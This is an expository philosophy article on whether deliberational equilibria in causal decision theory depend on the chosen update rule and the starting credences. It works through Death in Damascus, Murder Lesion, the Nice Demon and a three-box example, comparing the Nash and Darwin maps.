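# Do deliberational equilibria in decision theory depend on an arbitrary choice of dynamics?

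## Decisions that look worse as you make them, and the objection to deliberating about them

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when she is unsure what outcomes her acts will have. Its standard models assign her credences, which are degrees of belief between 0 and 1, and utilities, which measure how much she values each outcome. The expected utility of an act is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its possible outcomes. The usual advice is to pick an act with the highest expected utility.

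Theorists disagree about which probabilities should do the weighting. Evidential decision theorists use the agent's credence in each state of the world on the condition that she performs the act. Causal decision theorists object that an act may be a sign of a good state without helping to bring that state about. A decision, in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, should aim "for the good and not just signs of the good". They therefore divide the world into states that lie outside the agent's influence, and weight outcomes by her unconditional credence in each state. In the version that David Lewis published in 1981, the causal expected utility of an act *A* is

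$$U(A) = \sum_{K} P(K)\,u(A \wedge K)$$

where *K* ranges over those states, *P* is her credence and *u* is the utility of doing *A* in state *K*.

Since *P* is her current credence, it can change while she makes up her mind, sometimes only because she is leaning towards one act. Deliberational decision theorists hold that she should keep revising her credences until they stop changing, and then use them to decide. The worry is that where they settle may depend on how she revises them and where they began, and that there may be no rational requirement on either.

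### Death in Damascus

Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced the best-known case in 1978. Their version, which Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, quotes at length, adapts a tale that Somerset Maugham had used in a play. A man in Damascus runs into Death, who announces that he is coming for him tomorrow. The man knows that Death works from an appointment book, and that he will die if and only if the book names the city he is in on the day. The entry is weeks old and rests on a highly reliable prediction of where he will be. He can stay in Damascus or ride to Aleppo. With survival at 10 and death at 0, his payoffs are these:

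| | Book names Damascus | Book names Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 10 |
| Go to Aleppo | 10 | 0 |

Let *q* be his credence that the book names Aleppo. Staying has a causal expected utility of 10*q*, and going has 10(1 − *q*). So he should stay if he thinks the book more likely names Aleppo, and go if he thinks it more likely names Damascus.

But his suspicions depend on what he expects to do. Let *p* be his credence that he will go to Aleppo, and suppose he thinks the prediction is right 99 times in 100 whichever city he chooses, as Khan (2023) assumes in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*. Then *q* = 0.99*p* + 0.01(1 − *p*), and the two acts compare as follows.

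| Credence that he will go (*p*) | Credence that the book names Aleppo (*q*) | Utility of staying | Utility of going |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.206 | 2.06 | 7.94 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.794 | 7.94 | 2.06 |

To a man who leans towards staying in Damascus, going to Aleppo looks almost four times as good. If this leads him to lean just as strongly towards Aleppo, Damascus looks better by the same margin. In an unstable decision problem like this one, leaning towards any available act gives the agent evidence that another act would be better.

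Philosophers describe this problem in terms of ratifiability. An act is ratifiable if it still has maximal causal expected utility on the supposition that the agent has decided on it. Richard Jeffrey introduced the notion to help evidential decision theory with Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if he foresaw that the agent would take that box alone and leave a thousand dollars in the other. Taking both boxes is ratifiable in Newcomb's problem because, even if the agent becomes sure that she will take both and that the closed box is therefore empty, she still does a thousand dollars better by taking both than by taking only the closed one. The man in Damascus has no ratifiable act. On the supposition that he has decided to go, *q* is 0.99, so going is worth 0.1 and staying is worth 9.9. On the supposition that he has decided to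 stay, going is worth 9.9 and staying is worth 0.1.

If Death cannot foresee how a fair coin will land, tossing it to choose between the cities is ratifiable. Armendt responds with a variant due to Paul Weirich, in which Death would know that the man had randomised and would hunt him down wherever he was. More generally, Armendt warns against "solving" a problem by adding options to it. The man needs a way to assess the two options he has.

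### Letting the credences settle

The quantity *p* is an act credence, the probability a deliberating agent assigns to her performing a certain act. Isaac Levi argued that deliberation crowds out prediction, so that an agent who is still deciding has no degree of belief about what she will decide. James Joyce replied that a deliberator may legitimately have one. He added a principle of evidential autonomy, under which an agent who regards herself as free need not match her beliefs about her own acts to the evidence she already had about what she would do. The models below rely on Joyce's view because they need an act credence to start from.

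They also need a link from act credences to credences about the world. The natural link is the one in the formula for *q*, which holds fixed how likely each state is given each act and derives the unconditional credence in the state from *p*. This is called Jeffrey conditionalisation on the acts. The man then deliberates in a loop. He computes the expected utilities of the two acts and raises his credence that he will perform the better one. That changes *q*, so he computes the utilities again. His update rule determines how far he should raise his credence at each step, by turning current act credences and expected utilities into new act credences.

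A deliberational equilibrium is a state of credences that the rule leaves unchanged. In the symmetric story, it is a credence of one half for each city. At *p* = 0.5 both acts are worth 5, so comparing them gives him no reason to shift his credences in either direction.

Equilibria need not fall at the midpoint. Khan subtracts one unit of utility for the journey, so going to Aleppo yields 9 if the book names Damascus and −1 if it names Aleppo. Staying is still worth 10*q*, but going is now worth 9 − 10*q*, and the two are equal when *q* is 0.45. At 99 per cent reliability, that means a credence of about 0.449 in going. (Khan gives 0.474, which does not fit those payoffs.) Frank Arntzenius's *No Regrets* (2008) discusses a more lopsided case, taken from Andy Egan. Johnny can press a button that kills all psychopaths, which he would like to do unless he is one himself. He thinks that very unlikely,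 but he also thinks that only a psychopath would be at all likely to press. Leaning towards pressing is therefore evidence that he is a psychopath, which soon makes pressing look terrible. His credences settle when he gives pressing a probability of roughly one in ten.

Three philosophers have put this model to different uses. Brian Skyrms proposed it in 1982 and developed it in *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (1990). He wanted to describe agents for whom "the very process of deliberation may generate information" (quoted in Pacuit's *Models of Strategic Reasoning*), and to connect them with game theory. Under strong assumptions about what players know of each other, their joint resting points are exactly the Nash equilibria of the game, the combinations of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own. Arntzenius turns the model into a standard of rational choice,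 which he calls deliberational decision theory. On this theory, a rational person's credences are in equilibrium when she finishes deliberating, so she avoids decisions she can foresee regretting. Joyce, in "Regret and Instability in Causal Decision Theory" (2012), uses the model to defend causal decision theory against Egan's purported counterexamples. He holds that an agent should let her expected utilities guide her only once she has taken in all the free evidence that her deliberation supplies.

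### The objection

All of this gives the resting point a good deal of authority. The objection is that it may not deserve it.

1. The rational verdict in a decision problem is the one given at the equilibrium that deliberation reaches.
2. Which equilibrium deliberation reaches, or whether it reaches any, varies with the update rule and the starting credences.
3. Rationality fixes neither the update rule nor the starting credences.
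4. A rational verdict should not vary with something that rationality leaves open.

Someone who accepts the last three premises has a reason to give up the first, which is the central claim of deliberational decision theory. But premise 2 is about where deliberation ends and premise 4 is about verdicts, so the objector must also assume that different end points yield different verdicts, and in some problems they don't.

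Premise 2 is a mathematical claim that one can check problem by problem, while premise 3 is a claim about norms. Armendt observes that many update rules are possible, and the main restriction in the literature is Skyrms's requirement that an agent raise her credence only in acts that look better than what she currently expects from the problem as a whole. That requirement settles the direction of each step but not its size. Joyce's principle of evidential autonomy makes premise 3 easier to believe about starting credences. If a free agent need not derive her act credences from her prior evidence, it is hard to see why any one starting value would be correct.

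Premise 4 is more questionable than it looks. Two people with different beliefs about the weather may rationally differ over whether to carry an umbrella, and hardly anyone thinks that evidence fixes every such belief precisely. The objection here seems to be the narrower one that a hunch about what one will do, held before one has thought about it, shouldn't settle what one ought to do. In *Self-Reinforcing and Self-Frustrating Decisions*, Hare and Hedden call the general phenomenon Decision Dependence: in some cases, what an agent subjectively ought to do at a time depends on what she believes she will do at that time.

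Causal decision theory faces that complaint even without any dynamics. As Gallow puts it in *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability*, its advice changes as one makes up one's mind, and some theorists count this as a defect. Evaluating acts only at equilibrium is supposed to fix this, because the agent's passing leanings no longer count. If the objection is right, the fix is incomplete, because her initial leaning can still determine her choice by leading her to one equilibrium rather than another.

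Arntzenius acknowledges that, if one takes the dynamical model seriously, the equilibrium a rational person ends up in could depend on "his initial credences, and the exact form of his update rules". He adds that she might land in an equilibrium with lower utility than another that was available, which he calls "a bit unfortunate" for someone ideally rational. By that point he has already stopped taking the process literally for a different reason, which is that an ideally rational person would never pass through a stage at which she had the wrong credences. To answer the new worry, he adds the condition that such a person is always in an equilibrium to which no other is superior in utility. A few paragraphs later, he uses the same dependence to solve a coordination problem in games. If all players start from the same credences and know one another's update rules, those facts determine which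 Nash equilibrium they reach, so they no longer have the problem of coordinating on one.

Lauro and Huttegger's *Structural Stability in Causal Decision Theory* (2020) comes close to premises 2 and 3 combined. It argues that certain qualitative features of rational deliberation are "under-determined in a decision situation", and uses the point to defend causal decision theory against an argument of Hare and Hedden's. Khan proves a related result about an evidential model developed in Huttegger's *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (2023). In that model, deliberation gradually removes the correlation the agent sees between her act and the state of the world. Khan shows that the details of this removal make no difference in Newcomb's problem but can change the outcome in Death in Damascus. This makes premise 2 more credible as a general worry, but doesn't establish it for the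 causal theory, in which the utilities depend on that correlation only through its effect on the unconditional credences.

### Four things that might vary

"The result depends on the dynamics" can mean four things, and a rule may affect one of them and leave the others alone.

The set of equilibria contains every resting point, whether or not anyone reaches it, and it can differ between rules. If a man's rule only multiplies his existing credences, it can never revive an act with credence 0, so certainty that he will stay in Damascus is a resting point for him even though leaving looks far better. Another rule would move him off it at once. The set can also depend on how we value indecision, which is separate from the choice of rule. Skyrms values a state of indecision as the average of the acts' expected utilities, weighted by the act credences, which gives 5 at the midpoint of the table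 above. Schwarz, in *Decision problems without equilibria*, objects that if Death can foresee how the man's indecision will resolve, being undecided means certain death and is worth 0. Either city then looks better than remaining undecided, so on this valuation the problem has no equilibrium.

Deliberation may fail to converge even when an equilibrium exists. A man might start with credence 0.2 that he will go to Aleppo, see that Aleppo looks better and move to 0.8, then see that Damascus looks better and move back to 0.2, repeating the cycle indefinitely. At each step he raises his credence in the better-looking act, as Skyrms requires. One half is an equilibrium of his rule, but he never reaches it. Armendt notes that a deliberator who adjusts continuously must converge in Death in Damascus, while one who moves in discrete steps may oscillate unless the steps shrink suitably.

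When a problem has several equilibria, the starting point can determine which one deliberation reaches. Suppose the book belongs to a benefactor, who has left a prize worth 10 in the city it names and nothing in the other. Leaning towards a city then makes that city look better. Both acts are ratifiable, and a man who moves in small steps towards the better-looking act becomes certain of staying if his initial probability of going is below one half, and certain of going if it is above. Deliberation can also end in the unfortunate way Arntzenius had in mind. If the prize in Aleppo were worth only 6, a man who started with a 0.8 probability of going would still become certain of going, with an expected value of 5.94, when a settled decision to stay would have had an expected value of 9.9.

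Finally, the acts permitted after deliberation can stay the same even when the equilibrium moves. Whether the man with the costly journey settles at 0.449 or at some other intermediate value, he then regards the two cities as equally good, and on Armendt's and Joyce's view he may pick either. In the benefactor's version, the permitted act changes with the starting credence. How much this matters depends on what one takes a verdict to be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Arif Ahmed and Ralph Wedgwood reject the whole approach because they think deliberation should settle on an option. Arntzenius says that his theory evaluates an agent's final credences in her acts and does not specify which acts are rational. For him, a move from 0.449 to 0.474 would be a different verdict, even though on Joyce's view the man may still go to either city.

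## What the standard update rules share, and where they differ

A rule that seeks the good raises an act's credence only if the act's expected utility exceeds the status quo utility, and if any acts do exceed it, the rule raises their total credence. Many rules do this. Harper (1993) reports in *Dynamic Deliberation* that Skyrms's book concentrates on two, the Nash map and the Darwin map. Deliberation can come to rest at the same points under both maps, but it reaches them differently.

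### Murder Lesion

Both rules are easiest to follow in Murder Lesion, one of Egan's purported counterexamples to causal decision theory. Joyce (2012) gives numbers for it in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*. An agent has a gun aimed at a despot, Alfred, and cares only whether shooting him would improve life in her country. Killing him is worth 10, refraining is worth 0, and shooting and missing is worth −30, because it would enrage him. One person in five has a brain lesion that strengthens their nerve but makes their hands tremble. Eight in ten people with the lesion can bring themselves to shoot, and they always miss. One in ten people without it can bring themselves to shoot, and they always hit.

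If the agent knows only this about herself, her starting credence that she will shoot is 0.24. Her credence that she has the lesion is 2/3 conditional on shooting and 1/19 conditional on refraining. (Joyce prints the second figure as 0.055, but it is closer to 0.053.) Her unconditional credence in the lesion is 0.2, so shooting has an expected utility of 2 and looks better than refraining.

That changes as she becomes more confident that she will shoot. Let *p* be her credence in shooting and *L* the proposition that she has the lesion. If she revises by Jeffrey conditionalisation, 2/3 and 1/19 stay fixed, and

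$$P(L) = \tfrac{2}{3}\,p + \tfrac{1}{19}(1-p), \qquad U(\text{shoot}) = 10 - 40\,P(L)$$

The two acts are equally good when *P(L)* is 1/4, which requires *p* to be 9/28, or about 0.321. Shooting looks better when *p* is below that value, and refraining looks better when it is above.

Joyce derives the figure of 1/4 from the utilities alone, without deciding how the lesion and the choice are connected. The figure of 9/28 also requires the two conditional credences to stay fixed. If the agent instead held fixed that people with the lesion shoot 80 per cent of the time and people without it 10 per cent, a lesion credence of 1/4 would go with a credence of 0.275 in shooting. Joyce thinks this alternative is incompatible with seeing oneself as free, since it would keep the agent's credence in shooting between 0.1 and 0.8 however good or bad shooting looked. Whether or not he is right, the equilibrium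 changes here with the agent's view of what her choice is evidence for. That view is part of the description of the decision problem, and she could combine it with any update rule.

### The Nash map and the Darwin map

The Nash map comes from a construction that John Nash used to prove that every finite game has an equilibrium. Call the amount by which an act's expected utility exceeds the status quo its covetability, cov(*A*), and let this be zero if the act does not exceed the status quo. The new credence in *A* is then

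$$p'(A) = \frac{k\,p(A) + \mathrm{cov}(A)}{k + \sum_i \mathrm{cov}(A_i)}$$

where *k* is a positive number that Skyrms calls the index of caution. The higher it is, the less she moves at each step. In Murder Lesion the status quo utility starts at 0.24 × 2 = 0.48, so shooting has a covetability of 1.52 and refraining has none. With *k* = 10, the agent's credence in shooting goes from 0.24 to (2.4 + 1.52)/11.52, or 0.340.

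The Darwin map comes from evolutionary game theory, where a strategy spreads in proportion to how well it does compared with the population average. Here the status quo utility, *U*(SQ), plays the part of that average:

$$p'(A) = p(A)\,\frac{U(A)}{U(\mathrm{SQ})}$$

The formula breaks down if utilities are negative, so Joyce sets the lowest utility in the problem at zero. In Murder Lesion, this adds 30 to every utility. Shooting is then worth 32, refraining 30 and the status quo 30.48, and the credence in shooting rises only to 0.252.

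Joyce calls this rule Bayesian dynamics. On his reading, the agent learns her acts' current expected utilities and conditions on that information. Since she believes she is free to do whatever she judges best, learning that shooting looks better gives her evidence that she will shoot.

Skyrms relates the two ideas more cautiously. As Pacuit sets it out in his lecture slides, a Bayesian would want to apply Bayes' theorem:

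$$p'(A) = \frac{p(A)\,p(e \mid A)}{\sum_i p(A_i)\,p(e \mid A_i)}$$

where *e* is whatever the agent has learnt from her calculations. But Skyrms's deliberators have no such proposition in their probability space, and so no likelihoods *p*(*e* | *A*) to put into the formula. He assumes that the likelihoods increase with the newly calculated utilities. The Darwin map follows if they are proportional to the utilities, which is a stronger assumption. If they were proportional to the squares of the utilities, the first step in Murder Lesion would go to 0.264 instead of 0.252. Both would be applications of Bayes' theorem, and Joyce's point about freedom supports only the claim that a better-looking act should gain credence. So the Bayesian reading gives the rule a rationale without fixing the size of its steps.

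### Why the equilibria are the same

Skyrms showed that all rules that seek the good have the same equilibria, namely the states in which no available act has a higher expected utility than the status quo. The proof is short, and Pacuit discusses the result in *Dynamic Models of Rational Deliberation in Games*.

If some act has a higher expected utility than the status quo, the second condition requires the agent's total credence in all such acts to rise. The agent's credences therefore change, so the state is not an equilibrium.

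If no act does, the first condition rules out raising her credence in any act. Since her act credences sum to 1, none can fall unless another rises, so none of them change. Her credences about the world change only in response to these, so they don't change either, and the state is an equilibrium.

This description of the equilibria does not involve the update rule, so it holds for every rule that seeks the good. Because the status quo utility is an average, it can equal the highest utility only if every act with positive credence has that utility. In equilibrium, she is therefore either certain of a best act or divides her credence among acts tied for best, where "best" means best by the credences she has in that state. The man who became certain of riding to the smaller prize in Aleppo was in equilibrium, even though a different equilibrium would have been worth more to him.

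The theorem also shows that equilibria exist. The Nash map is continuous, so if the agent's credences about the world also vary continuously with her act credences, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the map has at least one fixed point. By the argument above, that point is an equilibrium of every other rule that seeks the good.

Joyce states the requirement more strictly than Skyrms. Acts with higher utility than the status quo must gain credence, acts with lower utility must lose it, and acts with equal utility must keep the same credence. The Nash map can violate this requirement when there are more than two acts, because an act equal in utility to the status quo loses credence whenever another act gains it. The map also reduces the credence of all acts below the status quo by the same proportion, however much their utilities differ. Pacuit lists this among the reasons for doubting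 that the map is a Bayesian rule. These differences affect how credence changes out of equilibrium, but not which states are equilibria.

### Certainty and the Darwin map

The Darwin map is an exception to the theorem when an act has credence zero, because it is one of the rules that cannot raise a credence from zero. If the agent is certain that she will refrain, shooting has an expected utility of about 7.9, but the Darwin map leaves her credences unchanged. The Nash map with *k* = 10 would raise her credence in shooting to 0.44 in one step. The Darwin map therefore seeks the good only while every act has positive credence. It has extra fixed points because it never moves an agent who is certain of an act, however bad the act is.

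Harper notes that Skyrms counts this in the rule's favour because Bayesian conditioning never changes a credence of 0 or 1 either. Skyrms adds that an agent who is absolutely sure what she will do has no need to deliberate. This is plausible if she has made up her mind for good reasons, but less plausible if she is sure she will refrain even though she can see that shooting is better.

Joyce has particular reason to be uneasy about such an agent. He holds that someone who sees herself as free and learns that one of two acts is better must become more confident that she will do it, unless she is already certain that she will. But conditioning can't raise a credence of zero, so the principle has to be restricted to acts that the agent has not ruled out.

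The extra fixed points do little harm if the agent starts with some credence in each act. At a credence of 0.001 in shooting, the Darwin map raises that credence by about a quarter at each step, so even a very small initial credence is enough to move her away from certainty that she won't shoot. Joyce also requires that a rule not reduce an act's credence to zero during deliberation unless the act has the minimum expected utility. His reason is that an act may become more attractive as it becomes less likely, as shooting does here.

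### Overshooting

Even with the same equilibrium and the same start, the paths can look very different. This table gives the agent's credence that she will shoot, with the equilibrium at 0.321:

| Step | Darwin map (30 added to utilities) | Nash map, *k* = 10 | Nash map, *k* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.240 | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| 1 | 0.252 | 0.340 | 0.698 |
| 2 | 0.263 | 0.335 | 0.094 |
| 3 | 0.272 | 0.331 | 0.851 |
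| 4 | 0.280 | 0.329 | 0.071 |
| 10 | 0.308 | 0.323 | 0.069 |

The first two columns converge, but the third ends up alternating between about 0.069 and 0.862. At a credence of 0.698 in shooting, the agent's credence that she has the lesion is 0.48 and shooting is worth −9.3, so she becomes almost certain that she will refrain. That makes the lesion look unlikely again, and she swings back toward shooting. Each revision goes in the right direction, but it relies on utilities that the revision itself makes badly out of date.

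Here, the result of deliberation does depend on the rule. For *k* below about 2.07, the equilibrium in Murder Lesion is unstable under the Nash map, so an agent who starts very close to 9/28 moves away from it. This is consistent with the theorem about shared equilibria, which covers where the equilibria are but not whether deliberation returns to them. The usual remedy is to take smaller steps by increasing *k*. *Deliberation Dynamics* (wo 2008), an online simulator of the Nash map, tells users to try this if they do not reach an equilibrium.

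But whether *k* = 1 is reckless and *k* = 10 cautious depends on the unit chosen for utility, and utilities have no natural unit. If Joyce had written −3, 1 and 0 instead of −30, 10 and 0, he would have described the same preferences, but every covetability would have been a tenth as large, and the Nash map with *k* = 1 would have followed the second column exactly.

The Darwin map is immune to changes of unit, because it uses only the ratio of two utilities, but it is sensitive to the choice of zero. If we add a constant *c* to every utility, the change in an act's credence becomes

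$$p'(A) - p(A) = p(A)\,\frac{U(A) - U(\mathrm{SQ})}{U(\mathrm{SQ}) + c}$$

The constant added to the utilities cancels from the numerator, so it doesn't affect the direction of each change or the equilibria at which every act has positive credence. It remains in the denominator, so a larger constant means smaller steps. Adding 300 instead of 30 in Murder Lesion cuts the first step from 0.252 to 0.241. Joyce removes the ambiguity by setting the lowest utility at zero. Skyrms suggests rescaling utilities to run from 0 to 1, which also removes it, and Harper follows this suggestion. Neither convention seems to be a requirement of rationality.

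Harper has a different complaint about the Darwin map's speed. In one of his games, a player eventually has to choose between an act worth 1 and an act worth 0.5, and she can learn nothing more about what her opponent will do by deliberating further. Her credence that she will choose the better act still rises only gradually, from 0.5 to 0.667, 0.8, 0.889 and 0.941, and after eight steps she hasn't settled on it. Skyrms had deliberators move gradually because later stages of deliberation may yield new information. Harper argues that when they can't, the map needs an extra rule to cut deliberation short.

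The slowness has a compensation. When there are two acts and the agent's conditional credences stay fixed, the Darwin map cannot overshoot. Let *O* be her odds on shooting, *p*/(1 − *p*). The map multiplies these odds by the ratio of the two acts' utilities, which gives

$$O' = O\,\frac{a_0 + a_1 O}{b_0 + b_1 O}$$

Here *a*₁ and *a*₀ are the utilities of shooting on the supposition that she will shoot and that she will refrain, and *b*₁ and *b*₀ are the utilities of refraining on the same suppositions. Since none of these is negative, *O*′ never falls when *O* rises. (The numerator of its derivative is *a*₀*b*₀ + 2*a*₁*b*₀*O* + *a*₁*b*₁*O*².) The new odds equal the old ones at equilibrium, so an agent who starts below the equilibrium stays below it, and one who starts above it stays above. The same holds in Death in Damascus. Suppose the man starts with a credence of 0.2 in going to Aleppo.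 His credence could swing between 0.2 and 0.8 forever under a cruder rule, but under the Darwin map it moves to 0.491 in one step and then approaches one half.

### Two acts in continuous time

Overshooting disappears if the agent revises continuously, and with two acts so does every other difference between the rules except speed. Let Δ be the expected utility of shooting minus that of refraining. Some algebra shows how much each map changes her credence in shooting at a single step:

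| | Shooting looks better (Δ > 0) | Refraining looks better (Δ < 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin map | *p*(1 − *p*)Δ / *U*(SQ) | *p*(1 − *p*)Δ / *U*(SQ) |
| Nash map | (1 − *p*)²Δ / (*k* + (1 − *p*)Δ) | *p*²Δ / (*k* − *p*Δ) |

In every cell, the change is Δ multiplied by a factor that is positive as long as *p* is strictly between 0 and 1. At *p* = 0, this factor is zero for the Darwin map but not for the Nash map, which is the exception about certainty mentioned earlier.

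With two acts, any other rule that seeks the good must agree about direction, because the better act is above the status quo and the worse one below it whenever both have positive credence. The agent's state of indecision is a single number, *p*, and Δ depends only on *p* once we fix how her credences about the world respond to it. Two agents who start at the same *p* and revise continuously therefore move in the same direction. Neither can pass an equilibrium, because she would have to reach it first and would stop there. So both approach the first equilibrium in their path through the same intermediate credences in the same order, and only the timing differs.

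This assumes that each agent's speed depends continuously on her current credences and is zero only at an equilibrium. A rule that slowed down over time could stall before reaching one. The argument also assumes that there are only two acts, since with three the credences can move in a plane, where two rules may take different paths. The equilibrium need not be unique.

Armendt holds that an agent who has to act before reaching equilibrium should maximise expected utility by her credences at that moment, and he quotes Skyrms's remark that her current utilities are "in a sense the decisionmaker's best estimate" of the final ones. In continuous time, the rules' difference in speed does not affect this advice for an agent who starts Murder Lesion at 0.24. She stays below 0.321 throughout, so shooting looks better at every moment before equilibrium, whichever rule she follows. In discrete time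 the advice can differ. After one revision, shooting is worth 1.7 to an agent who uses the Darwin map and −0.46 to one who uses the Nash map with *k* = 10. If they had to act at that point, on Armendt's view the first should shoot and the second should refrain, though they began with the same credences and preferences.

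## When the rule or the starting credences change the choice

In Murder Lesion, the agent can settle in only one state, because leaning towards either act makes the other look better. When leaning towards an act makes that same act look better, there are several states the agent could settle in, and the agent can end up in only one of them.

### The Nice Demon

Skyrms introduced an example of this kind in 1982. A demon has predicted whether the agent will do *A* or *B*, and she trusts its predictions completely. It rewards her only if she does what it predicted. Weirich (1986), in *Decisions in Dynamic Settings*, gives the payoffs:

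| | Demon predicted *A* | Demon predicted *B* |
|---|---|---|
| Do *A* | 1 | 0 |
| Do *B* | 0 | 2 |

Let *p* be her credence that she will do *A*. Since she trusts the demon, *p* is also her credence that it predicted *A*, so *A* has an expected utility of *p* and *B* has 2(1 − *p*). The two are equal when *p* is 2/3. The three equilibria are certainty of *A*, certainty of *B*, and the mixture at *p* = 2/3.

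The mixture is unstable. If *p* is slightly above 2/3, *A* is better than the status quo and *B* is worse, so any rule that seeks the good must raise *p*. That makes *A* look better still, so her credence in *A* keeps rising. If the rule is continuous (small changes in her credences make only small changes in the revised ones), her credence can only converge on an equilibrium, and the only one above 2/3 is certainty of *A*. By the same reasoning, an agent who starts below 2/3 becomes certain of *B*. The size of the steps doesn't affect where she ends up, because every step leads away from the mixture and so can't overshoot it.

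An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting credences from which deliberation ends at that equilibrium. Here the basins are the same for all these rules, so only the starting credence determines whether deliberation ends at *A* or *B*. Under the Darwin map, an agent who starts with a credence of 0.68 in *A* reaches 0.99 after six steps, while one who starts at 0.65 falls to 0.02. The first agent ends up expecting 1 and the second expecting 2.

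Making *B* more attractive shrinks the basin of *A* without removing it. If *B*'s payoff were 99, an agent who began with a credence of 0.995 in *A* would still end up certain of *A*. The basin disappears if the demon is unreliable enough. If she thought the demon was right only 60 per cent of the time whichever act she chose, her credence that it had predicted *A* could never exceed 0.6, and *B* would look better whatever her starting credence. So the starting credence matters only when she takes her act to be strong enough evidence about the prediction.

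Weirich thinks that *B* is the rational choice, although both acts are ratifiable. He uses the case against Harper's rule that the agent should choose the ratifiable act with the highest expected utility at the last moment of deliberation. If she is then fairly sure she will do *A*, the rule recommends *A*. Weirich objects that these expected utilities are out of date by the time she decides, since they leave out what she would learn from the decision itself. Deciding on *B* would make her sure of getting 2. He allows that recommending *A* may be plausible if thinking takes time, but he assumes it takes none.

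A causal decision theorist can answer that the demon has already made its prediction. If the agent is 90 per cent sure that it predicted *A*, then *B* has an expected utility of only 0.2, which gives her a good reason not to do *B*. It is still troubling that her credence began as a hunch about herself.

If she must start with equal credences in her acts instead of a hunch, she ends up at *B* in the Nice Demon. In a two-player game that Harper describes, however, equal credences lead to what he considers the wrong solution. One player can take a safe option worth 0.6 to her, or play *L* or *R*, whose value depends on the other player's reply. He argues that rational players would reach *L* and the reply that suits it, which gives her 1 and gives the other player as much as the safe option does. But from equal credences, *L* and *R* are worth 0.5 each, so she moves towards the safe option.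 Her credences in *L* and *R* stay equal as they fall, so the other player never gets a reason to prefer one reply. The Darwin map, the Nash map and a later rule of Skyrms's, which treats each round of deliberation as an observation of what the players do, all end with the safe option. Harper concludes that the theory needs some way to criticise starting credences. He adds that this criticism would look a lot like classical game theory, in which a player reasons about the game to work out what the other will do.

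### Three boxes

In all of these cases, the chosen act depends on the starting credences and not on the rule. In continuous time, the rule can change the chosen act only if there are at least three acts. The status quo utility is an average of the acts' utilities, so at most one of two acts can exceed it. With three acts, two can exceed it at once. Seeking the good then requires their total credence to rise, but doesn't determine how the increase is divided between them.

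In an invented example, the demon offers a red, a green and a blue box, and has put a prize only in the one it predicted the agent would take. The prize is worth 2 in red, 4 in green and 1 in blue. The agent starts with credences of 0.50, 0.24 and 0.26 that she will take red, green and blue. Each box's expected utility is its prize multiplied by her credence that she will take it, so red has 1.00, green 0.96 and blue 0.26. Red and green both exceed the status quo, which is worth 0.798.

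| Step | Darwin: red | Darwin: green | Nash (*k* = 1): red | Nash (*k* = 1): green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.240 | 0.500 | 0.240 |
| 1 | 0.627 | 0.289 | 0.515 | 0.295 |
| 2 | 0.697 | 0.296 | 0.456 | 0.406 |
| 3 | 0.735 | 0.265 | 0.299 | 0.611 |
| 4 | 0.794 | 0.206 | 0.169 | 0.780 |
| 6 | 0.965 | 0.035 | 0.072 | 0.906 |

An agent who follows the Darwin map ends up certain of taking the red box, with an expected utility of 2, while an agent who follows the Nash map ends up certain of taking the green box, with an expected utility of 4. They choose differently even though they started with the same credences and preferences and both rules seek the good.

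In this problem, each step of the Darwin map squares every box's expected utility and divides it by the status quo utility, so the box that starts with the highest expected utility always keeps the lead. The Nash map adds nearly as much to green's credence as to red's, because green's expected utility exceeds the status quo by nearly as much and the addition isn't scaled by current credence. But each extra unit of credence raises green's expected utility by 4 and red's by only 2, so green overtakes red after one step, with an expected utility of 1.18 to red's 1.03.

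Smaller steps don't remove the disagreement. If both agents revise continuously, the Darwin agent still ends with red. But the Nash agent's credence in green at first grows almost four times as fast as its credence in red, and green soon overtakes red in expected utility.

Joyce's stricter requirement, that every act above the status quo must gain credence, excludes the Nash map here, because red is above the status quo at the second step and loses credence. But another rule satisfies the requirement and still leads to green. Under this rule, the agent takes credence only from boxes below the status quo, in small steps, and shares it among those above in proportion to their covetability. Green overtakes red once blue has lost about 0.05 of credence. As blue's credence falls further, the status quo utility rises above red's, and red starts losing credence too.

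All three rules have the same seven equilibria: certainty of each box, a mixture of each pair, and a mixture of all three. The rules differ in where the basins meet, so they give different results only for agents who start near a boundary. With the credence in blue held at 0.26, the Darwin map and the Nash map with *k* = 1 give different results only if the credence in red starts between about 0.493 and 0.513. The example shows that the rule can change the choice, but it gives no reason to think that this happens often.

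### Rock, paper, scissors

A rule can also determine whether deliberation ends. Suppose the agent plays rock, paper, scissors against a prediction of her own move that she trusts completely. A win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. Leaning towards rock makes paper look better, leaning towards paper makes scissors look better, and leaning towards scissors makes rock look better. If the rule can raise an act's credence from zero, the only equilibrium is a credence of one third in each move.

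With two acts, continuous revision was enough to reach such an equilibrium. With three it isn't. In continuous time, the Darwin map becomes what evolutionary game theorists call the replicator dynamics, and Heller (2026), in *Replicator Dynamics Simulation for Three-Strategy Games*, shows it cycling in rock, paper, scissors. The reason is short. Up to a factor for speed, each credence grows at a percentage rate equal to its act's utility minus the status quo utility. For the product of the three credences, this gives

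$$\frac{d}{dt}\log(p_R\,p_P\,p_S) = U(R)+U(P)+U(S)-3\,U(\mathrm{SQ}) = 0$$

because the three utilities sum to zero and the status quo utility is always zero. The product therefore never changes. It is largest at the equilibrium, so an agent who starts anywhere else can't get there. If she starts with 0.4 for rock and 0.3 for each of the others, each credence goes on swinging between about 0.27 and 0.40.

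The Nash rule does get there. In the continuous form that Khan gives, the credence in each act changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp(A)}{dt} = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(A) - p(A)\,C}{k + C}$$

where *C* is the sum of the covetabilities. Let *W* be the sum of their squares, which is zero only at equilibrium. Because every win in this problem mirrors a loss, most of the terms in the derivative of *W* cancel, leaving

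$$\frac{dW}{dt} = -\frac{2\,W\,C}{k+C}$$

This is negative everywhere except at the equilibrium, so her credences converge on one third each from any start.

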